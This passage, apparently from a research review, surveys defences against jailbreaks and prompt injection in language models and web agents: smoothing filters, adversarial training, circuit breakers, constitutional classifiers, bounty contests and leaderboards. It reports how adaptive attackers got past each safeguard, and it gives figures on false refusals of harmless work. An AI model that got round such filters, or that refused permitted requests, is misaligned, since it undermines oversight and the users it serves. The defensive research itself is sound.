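| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | 6 | about 4.6 million |

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the small filter took an average of 0.30 seconds per prompt to cover one block of up to 20 tokens, but 28.11 seconds to cover six separate tokens. A faster version, which checked a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts, caught over 90 per cent of attacks at the end of the prompt in under 0.03 seconds, but it gives no certified guarantee.

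Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of texts, independently each time, 21 checks would wrongly refuse about 10 per cent of harmless prompts. Real checks overlap heavily, and Kumar and colleagues also trained the smaller filter, DistilBERT, on shortened harmless prompts. When the procedure checked for additions at the end of a prompt, the false-refusal rate was at most about 3 per cent with Llama 2 and 2 per cent with DistilBERT. However, ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and real users may send more ambiguous ones.

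Rando and colleagues objected that a ban on harmful output gives designers no natural starting point to draw a region around. Erase-and-check starts from each request that its filter already recognises as harmful and draws a region around it. It does not protect against requests that the filter misses, or against an attacker who rewrites a request instead of adding to it. The 100 per cent figure also comes from AdvBench, which is an easy collection. When Bayoumi and colleagues tried it on undefended models, only 0.7 per cent of its requests succeeded, so they set it aside.

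### Adversarial training on internal representations

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its layers then process. An attack algorithm can move an embedding by a small amount in any direction, as it would a picture. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this for adversarial training. For each harmful request x, the simulated attacker takes ten steps to find a change δ, within a small ℓ2 distance of each embedding, that makes a harmful answer more likely. Training then lowers

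−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each text. The first two terms favour refusing the altered request. The third preserves ordinary answers, because without it the model could do well by refusing everything.

An earlier method, R2D2, searched for new strings of text during training. It took about 1,568 seconds per training batch, compared with 3.2 seconds for the embedding method, and used at least 299 times as much computation overall.

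Most points near an embedding do not correspond to any token, so an attacker who can only type cannot reach them. Resistance to changes in embeddings does not guarantee resistance to changes in text, but in the experiments much of it carried over. On 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 10 per cent of the time against the model Zephyr after embedding training and 40 per cent after R2D2. PAIR still succeeded often against two other models trained with the same loss. One of these, Phi-3-mini, resisted every attack tried when it was trained with a different loss, but with zero successes in 40 attempts, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent. Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned another model in the same way but without simulated attacks, and found no improvement.

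They also found a serious flaw in how researchers had measured the side effects of hardening. R2D2 had done reasonably well on standard tests of ability, but many of these were run without the formatting that marks a chat. In a chat, the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" because it had learned to refuse the blunt style of its training examples. Models trained on embeddings refused far fewer of 40 harmless requests written in that style. Even so, allowing larger adversarial changes during training made models more robust but less capable, as it does for image classifiers.

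Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the simulated attacker alter the signals in four deeper layers as well, on the theory that these layers represent more abstract features. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, without any simulated attack.

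| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Average success of six tests | 19.6 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Highest success of the six | 48.8 | 14.3 | 6.8 |

One of the six tests used plain harmful requests and the others used attacks. Training with internal attacks took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much on a similar model. The remaining success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were false positives. But they also found prompts by hand that still worked, so a determined person might still succeed despite the low averages.

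### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse altered requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried instead to disrupt the harmful answer itself. They reasoned that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model's internal signals while writing it should be similar. The designer therefore needs examples of harmful answers rather than a list of attacks.

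The method trains a modified copy of the model by comparing its signals with those of the original. If h and h′ are the original and modified signals on harmful text, and r and r′ are those on harmless text, training minimises

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖r − r′‖₂

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The signal (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). The first term therefore pushes the signals for harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that the model breaks off or writes nonsense. The second term keeps the signals for harmless text unchanged. Training starts with only the first term and ends with both weighted equally. To limit false refusals, the harmless text includes innocent requests that sound dangerous.

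Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench under ten conditions, nine of which were attacks they had not used in training. The attack success rates are averages, in per cent, and MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10.

| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 76.7 | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B | R2D2 | 31.7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8 | 7.53 |
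| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 38.1 | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8 | 8.00 |

These results suggested that a model could become much more robust with almost no loss of ability, but they did not hold up against later attacks. In the one condition of ten that let the attacker change embeddings directly, Zou and colleagues reported attack success rates of 15.7 per cent on Mistral and 9.6 per cent on Llama 3. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and succeeded every time. Changing embeddings requires access to the model's internals, so it remained unclear whether a user of a hosted chatbot could do as well. Nasr and colleagues answered this for HarmBench in the 2025 audit of 12 defences, reaching a 100 per cent success rate using text alone.

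Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers as a defence that trains on a fixed set of examples, and argue that only training against attacks re-optimised at each step has produced meaningful robustness. By that standard, training on internal representations is more promising, because its simulated attacker adapts as the model changes. But the published results for this method come from its designers' own tests, as the early results for circuit breakers did.

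### Model size, training and reasoning time

Howe and colleagues studied how robustness changes with scale in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classification tasks. Larger models were consistently more robust only after adversarial training, which took fewer examples but more computation for larger models. Attackers gained steadily from using more computation, and for every model studied they gained faster than defenders did from extending adversarial training. Extrapolating the trend across model sizes suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with larger models.

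Defenders can also have the model use more computation while it answers. In January 2025, OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that its o1-preview and o1-mini models resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero without any adversarial training. Important exceptions included requests for which the rules were unclear about what the model should refuse.

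The balance of computation between attacker and defender also depends on how often each has to do the work. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while their defence needs at most about 20 per prompt. But the attacker needs to produce a string only once, and it may work on several requests and models, while the defender has to run extra queries for every prompt, including the harmless ones. A provider that made ten copies of each of a million prompts would need nine million extra runs. Other attacks also need much less computation than GCG. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiments, a full series of attempts at one harmful request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

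The training method also matters. R2D2 used more than 700 times as much computation as training on internal attacks but gave similar or weaker protection, so a scaling curve for one form of adversarial training may be a poor guide to another.

### Layered filters under repeated attack

In November 2026, Bayoumi and colleagues compared defences that need no training, using 300 requests from HarmBench. Their fixed attacker sent each request once, while their adaptive attacker, another small language model, had up to ten attempts and could revise each one after seeing the reply.

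A self-reminder follows the user's message with a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting marks the message as data and tells the model not to treat it as instructions. The layered defence combines both, then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and replace it with a refusal if the answer looks harmful. The table gives attack success and false-refusal rates as percentages. The harmless requests came from XSTest and were written to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals.

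| Model | Defence | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-reminder | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Spotlighting | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
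| Llama-3.1-8B | Layered | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

The fixed test was also misleading about which defence to choose. On Llama, it showed almost no difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, but the adaptive attacker succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting. The layered defence had the lowest attack success rates throughout, although its lead over the self-reminder on Llama under adaptive attack was small enough to be due to chance.

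Most of the attacker's gain came from trying repeatedly. Against the layered defence, an attacker who could see Qwen's replies succeeded on 48 of 100 sampled requests, while one who could not see them succeeded on 41. Making refusals less informative would therefore help little.

Checking the answer was more worthwhile than adding instructions to the prompt. On Qwen, fixed attacks succeeded 20.3 per cent of the time with spotlighting alone, 18.3 per cent with both input measures, and 9.7 per cent when the output check was added. The check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, and it needs only one short extra run per request. However, if a model fails to recognise harm in its own answer, the check will let that answer through.

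An earlier version applied the input measures only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, to avoid affecting ordinary users. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. Any design that uses a lightweight test to decide which inputs receive the measures has this drawback.

### Defences for web agents

A web agent is a model that clicks and types on websites for a user, so a prompt injection can make it take actions as well as write text. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences on simulated pages with misleading pop-ups. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's final step, such as downloading a file, before any alarm was raised. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had at most ten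 rounds to revise a page.

The experiments used two agents built on the same model. One saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the defences in each class that did best against the fixed pages.

| Defence | Class | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Page-reading agent, fixed | Page-reading agent, adaptive |
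|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.0 | not tested | 89.3 | not tested |
| SnapGuard | Detector for injected content | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction | Check on each proposed action | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| In-context defence | Examples added to the prompt | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

Most other defences did little even against the fixed pages. Several had stopped nearly all attacks in an older benchmark that used pop-ups with an openly stated purpose, so they protected mainly against the kind of attack their designers expected. Across all the defences, the adaptive attacker succeeded about 92 per cent of the time against both agents.

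SnapGuard's good results on the fixed pages came almost entirely from a test of how visually complex the screenshot was. Like the image detector that relied on the blank borders around handwritten digits, SnapGuard detected a side effect of particular attacks, and an attacker could remove that side effect.

DeAction relied less on the appearance of the page because it compared each action with the user's task. It held up better than SnapGuard on the page-reading agent, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs there, compared with 5 of 60 on the screenshot agent. The detectors raised no false alarms in the same runs.

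Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate then fell from 87.0 per cent to zero on the page-reading agent and from 91.5 per cent to zero on the screenshot agent. But when they replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices, false alarms rose from 1.1 per cent to 76.7 per cent on the page-reading agent and 38.9 per cent on the screenshot agent. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. By contrast, the thresholds of the rapid-response filters held false refusals roughly steady. The zero rates seem to come from a fixed set of attack pages, so they do not show how the retrained detector would fare against an attacker who adapted to it.

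## Records from deployed systems and paid attackers

A company with millions of users could not deploy a detector that treats most legitimate pop-ups as attacks. It has to keep false refusals rare while attackers, some of whom it pays, look for ways past its filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best documented defence of this kind, a pair of filters for Claude models. Filters against phishing pages and malware have been in use longer, and researchers have studied the attackers they face in practice.

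### Filters trained from written rules

The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that the model may and may not produce. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic turns the rules into filters in four steps:

1. Write rules that divide content into permitted and forbidden classes.
2. Have Claude write a large number of requests and answers for every class.
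3. Translate these examples into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Train one filter to check requests and another to check answers. Include harmless requests from a contractor in the training data to reduce false refusals.

This is an anticipation defence, so its designers have to predict both what attackers will ask for and how they will disguise it. The rules cover the subject matter, which changes slowly, while the rewritten examples cover the disguises, which can change within days. If attackers turn to a new subject, the designers can add a rule and generate examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

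### The 2025 version

Anthropic tested two versions in different ways, using human attackers for the prototype. The company gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent a total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical.

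The company then built a version that needed less computation and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Without the filters, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent with them. The filters increased computation by 23.7 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. These figures come from the version tested on fixed prompts, whereas the two months of human attacks targeted the prototype.

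In February 2025, the public had a week to attack a guarded model, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight questions, none before the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

Partial successes were much more common. Of the 13,960 people who tried the demonstration, 339 got past at least one question. Counting only universal jailbreaks makes sense if an attacker needs many correct answers to do harm, as someone building a weapon might, but it is a poor measure when a single answer is dangerous.

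The demonstration also differed from real use. An automated grader made the participants' task easier by telling them whether an answer was detailed enough. The company left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could retrain them on successful attacks, as in the rapid-response experiments.

### Reading the request and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the original pair of filters further and found weaknesses that came from reading each side of a conversation separately, because some answers look harmless without the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single filter that checks the answer in the context of the request while the model is still writing. This used 50 per cent more computation than the original pair, so they looked for ways to use it only on suspicious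 exchanges.

Their final design first uses a linear probe, which scores each token by multiplying the model's internal signals by learned weights and adding the results. The model has already computed these signals, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

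The training data label whole conversations, but the probe has to give a score before the conversation ends. Two conversations may begin identically and only one of them become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give their shared opening a 50 per cent probability of harm. To avoid this, the training loss gives each token t the weight

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score at that token, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum covers every token s. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how much the weights differ. If three tokens score −3, −3 and 2, the third receives about 99 per cent of the weight. The probe can therefore learn to flag the harmful part without a penalty for treating the opening as harmless.

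When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. On about 7,000 exchanges written by human testers, the combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights using the same 7,000 exchanges, which can make a result look better than it is, but exactly equal weights did almost as well.

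Like the earlier version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence, this design depends on its first stage, because an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second. The designers can lower the probe's threshold without refusing more harmless requests outright, since the probe only decides which exchanges the second stage examines. In a test on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges.

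### Weaknesses found per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four designs, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table lists the designs in order of development.

| Design | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per thousand queries | Production traffic refused, per cent | Computation (original = 100) |
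|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a universal jailbreak, and they took 30 hours to find its one serious weakness. Four of the attacks on the original pair had obtained answers to all eight questions.

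However, one weakness is too few to give a reliable rate. If we treat such discoveries as random events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the last design is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the original pair's rate. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the original, a result this good would occur by chance between 4 and 5 per cent of the time. Reading the request and the answer together therefore probably helped, but we cannot rank the three newer designs from these results. The rewards, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests.

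The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two separate classifiers. Expert attackers outside the programme did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find a universal jailbreak for the last design could also reflect who tested it.

Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of the questions on a difficult science test correctly. When the researchers put the questions in the form that two jailbreaks required, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers might find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

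The researchers found that some failures came from bugs in the surrounding software rather than from misclassification. These bugs could let harmful exchanges through, so a provider has to test the whole system as well as its filters.

Anthropic developed the filters, chose the forbidden questions, paid the attackers and graded the answers with language models. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also attacked various versions, but the rates in the table come from Anthropic's own programme.

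### Harmless requests refused in production

Cunningham and colleagues compare two refusal rates that measure different things, 0.38 per cent from 2025 and 0.05 per cent for the last design. The 2025 figure is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in 5,000 conversations. The 0.05 per cent is the share of all queries that the last design would have blocked during a month of shadow deployment, in which filters run on live traffic without affecting the replies.

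Their table gives the original pair a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent on production traffic. The last design reduced refusals by about a third relative to that rate, compared with seven-eighths relative to 0.38 per cent. Its rate is slightly higher than those of the two designs before it, but it needs much less computation. Even these comparisons are rough, because the rates come from different periods and, for the earlier designs, from the first week after release.

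Even low refusal rates affect many people at this scale. Across ten million harmless exchanges, a rate of 0.05 per cent blocks 5,000, 0.073 per cent blocks 7,300 and 0.38 per cent blocks 38,000. The production figures include queries that were rightly blocked, so the number wrongly blocked is probably somewhat lower.

An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. If 1 per cent of the ten million exchanges concerned chemistry or biology, and all 5,000 refusals fell on them, people working in those fields would have 5 per cent of their exchanges refused. The true distribution is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Filters against cyberattacks create a similar problem for security staff who test their employer's systems, because this work may require the same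 code an intruder would use.

The extra computation has fallen much further. If the original pair added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run a model, as in the 2025 tests, a system that needs 3.5 per cent as much computation as that pair would add less than 1 per cent. Randomised smoothing, by comparison, multiplies the computation for every input by thousands.

### The price of breaking four models

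Outside tests allow a comparison between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models in July 2026. They began with 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

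The attacks asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive or cyber threats. Each attack was first tried on 8 requests per subject, and those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more. Attacks that passed this second round were then tried on all 72 requests in the subject. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72, a looser definition than Anthropic used in its contests. The costs in the table are for the random search, and the lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

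| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. For the two unbroken models, they are only lower limits. Even if about 0.3 per cent of random attacks work, 1,000 of them could all fail.

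Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and mention constitutional classifiers and similar filters at OpenAI. These results are the best independent evidence that anticipation defences can stop widely available attacks on a leading model. But the test treated each model and its safeguards as one system, so it can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's own training.

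The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not change after a failure, whereas Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker could adapt. Timm and colleagues therefore describe their test as a minimum standard. Their automatic graders were also conservative. In a check against human judgement, they missed 23.6 per cent of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, using more determined attacks, found jailbreaks for every system it tested. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took far longer to find than those for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation. Davies concludes that the gains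 came from investment in safeguards, which fits the large differences that FAR.AI found between models of the same generation.

### Millions of attempts in public contests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for newer models, partly from public contests in which the company pays people to attack AI systems. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8 per cent. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent.

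A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at a rate of 0.3 per cent, and a 94 per cent chance at 2.8 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or repeat an approach that will never work. In the November contest, only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success.

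Gray Swan also runs private sets of jailbreaks against each new release. Single attempts got help with biological weapons 2.9 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent of the time from Gemini 4 Neon. These rates cannot be compared with the 0.005 weaknesses per thousand queries that Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic reported, because Gray Swan counts each successful attempt. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attacks that got answers to at least six of eight questions, and counted each attack once however many queries went into it.

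### Scoring the answers to harmless requests

All 360 test requests in FAR.AI's comparison were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that also tests whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. Each model's score is based on the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

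The weighting matters when two models make different kinds of mistake. If an average counted refusals twice as much as answers, a model that refused 99 per cent of harmful requests and answered 80 per cent of harmless ones would score 92.7, and so would one that refused 90 per cent and answered 98 per cent. A hospital's research department and the operator of a children's website might reasonably choose different models, so the two separate rates are more informative than the combined score.

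The harmless requests concern the same subjects as the harmful ones, which makes them a better test than ordinary conversation. However, Artificial Analysis restricted the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. Filters probably refuse the most legitimate work in those areas, so a good score does not show that such refusals are rare.

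The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place, but runs models with downloadable weights without separate safety filters. This reflects what a determined attacker could do, since the owner of a copy can remove any filter. Constitutional classifiers therefore protect only models that stay on the developer's computers. Smoothing built into a model's weights remains in a downloaded copy, although its owner can train the copy further. Models with downloadable weights also did worst in a new tracker of autonomous agents, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026).

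### Real attackers of phishing and intrusion detectors

Criminals were trying to evade machine-learning filters long before people began jailbreaking chatbots. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues studied 100 phishing pages made to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in which participants tried to fool phishing detectors. They could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

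Adversarial training and most robustness tests assume that attackers compute gradients. If real attackers use simpler methods, defenders may be giving up accuracy on clean inputs and using extra computation to protect against attacks that don't happen.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in network traffic, are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. An outsider doesn't have the detector's parameters and usually cannot query it. The features also constrain one another, so an attacker cannot, for instance, change the average size of the packets in a connection without changing the number of packets or the total amount of data. The paper also concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks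 and little benefit in this setting.

A company that catches an altered page or file can see what changed, but not how the attacker chose the change. Someone who computed gradients on a substitute model could produce a page that looks like the result of trial and error. Investigators' lack of confirmed cases therefore doesn't show that there are none.

A weakness found using gradients can also matter when attackers don't use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) discusses attackers who try random changes and keep the ones that help. Gradients mainly make the search more efficient by identifying the most useful changes. A detector is vulnerable to both kinds of search if small changes to a malicious file can change its answer.

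### Feature lists and working files

Malware detectors usually convert a program into a list of features before classifying it. Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, records whether each of many components and commands is present. Researchers can simulate an attack by changing entries in this list, which is easy, or by changing the app itself, which is much harder because the app still has to run. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a detector on altered feature lists prepares it for altered apps.

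They used three detectors: Drebin, a neural-network version of Drebin, and MaMaDroid, which measures how an app's code moves between groups of functions. For each detector, they compared two forms of retraining. In both, they repeatedly altered malicious examples, tested the detector on them, added them to the training data and retrained the detector. One form altered only the feature lists, while the other altered real apps.

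Retraining on altered feature lists gave little or no protection against altered apps, and in some cases the detector caught fewer of them than before. The gap between this and retraining on altered real apps was as large as 96 per cent. Retraining on real apps altered in one way sometimes also helped against apps altered in other ways.

An altered list may not correspond to any working program. Changing an entry from 1 to 0 can mean removing a component that the malware needs, so the detector learns to recognise apps that no attacker could use. A single edit to an app's code can also change many entries at once. If it changes 20, a defence that keeps the detector's answer stable for up to three changed entries will not cover that edit, although it will cover many combinations of changes that would break the app.

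Berger and colleagues assumed that attackers know which features the detector uses but not the model itself. They excluded attackers with full knowledge and attacks that only add inactive code. Their good results for retraining on real apps therefore apply to a fairly narrow group of attacks, each of which takes an expert to build. This narrow scope does not weaken the finding that training on feature lists fails, because attackers with limited knowledge were enough to show it.

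### How well the defences matched their attackers

Smoothing defences are suited to attackers who must keep their changes small by some measure. The phishers and malware writers in these studies could change as much as they liked, provided the page still fooled a person or the program still ran. A designer could in principle define a region around each app that contains only working variants, but Berger and colleagues note that some robust training methods need features that vary continuously, and Drebin's are all binary.

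Defences that anticipate attacks also often failed to predict what attackers did. Detectors retrained on altered feature lists were prepared for files that nobody could run. Anthropic included known jailbreak styles in its training data, but some attackers succeeded by exploiting the separation between the two filters, so its researchers had to redesign the system as well as retrain it.

The filters had the advantage that their owner could correct them. Anthropic changed their architecture and reduced their cost within a year, and it did not have to retrain the model they protected for every new attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* similarly argues that intrusion detectors that keep changing are especially difficult to evade, because an attack prepared against one version may fail against the next. None of the deployments described here relied mainly on smoothing, so their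 results cannot show how it would have performed against the same attackers.

### Successes that nobody recorded

A filter's log lists only the exchanges it blocked. A filter that blocks 950 of 1,000 attacks therefore produces the same number of log entries as one that blocks all of 950. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent could mean that attacks are rare or that the system misses many of them. Collections of phishing pages and malware have the same problem, because they contain only examples that somebody noticed.

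Contests reduce the problem by paying attackers to report their successes, but blocked attempts still affect the counts. In its first contest, Anthropic counted a participant as active only after at least 15 queries and three blocks. In the later contests, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the filters had refused more than 5 per cent of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This rule is sensible for a contest with prizes, but in ordinary traffic a similar rule would miss an attacker who succeeded at the first attempt and never triggered a block.

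People who find jailbreaks outside a contest may also not report them. Criminals have an obvious reason not to, since a reported jailbreak may be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

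Some undetected successes may do no harm because the model's answers are wrong. An attacker who receives instructions for a weapon has no contest grader to check them and must find out whether they work. Timm and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the answers they obtained, but they cite recent research which found that the loss of ability caused by jailbreaks disappears as models become more capable. Defenders therefore cannot count on wrong answers for protection.

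Secret testing can reveal some of what the logs miss. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots first refused, then gave information that the office considered viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate how often this happens. A provider could run thousands of such tests on its own system and count how many attacks its filters missed, but the result would apply only to the kinds of attack its testers had thought of.
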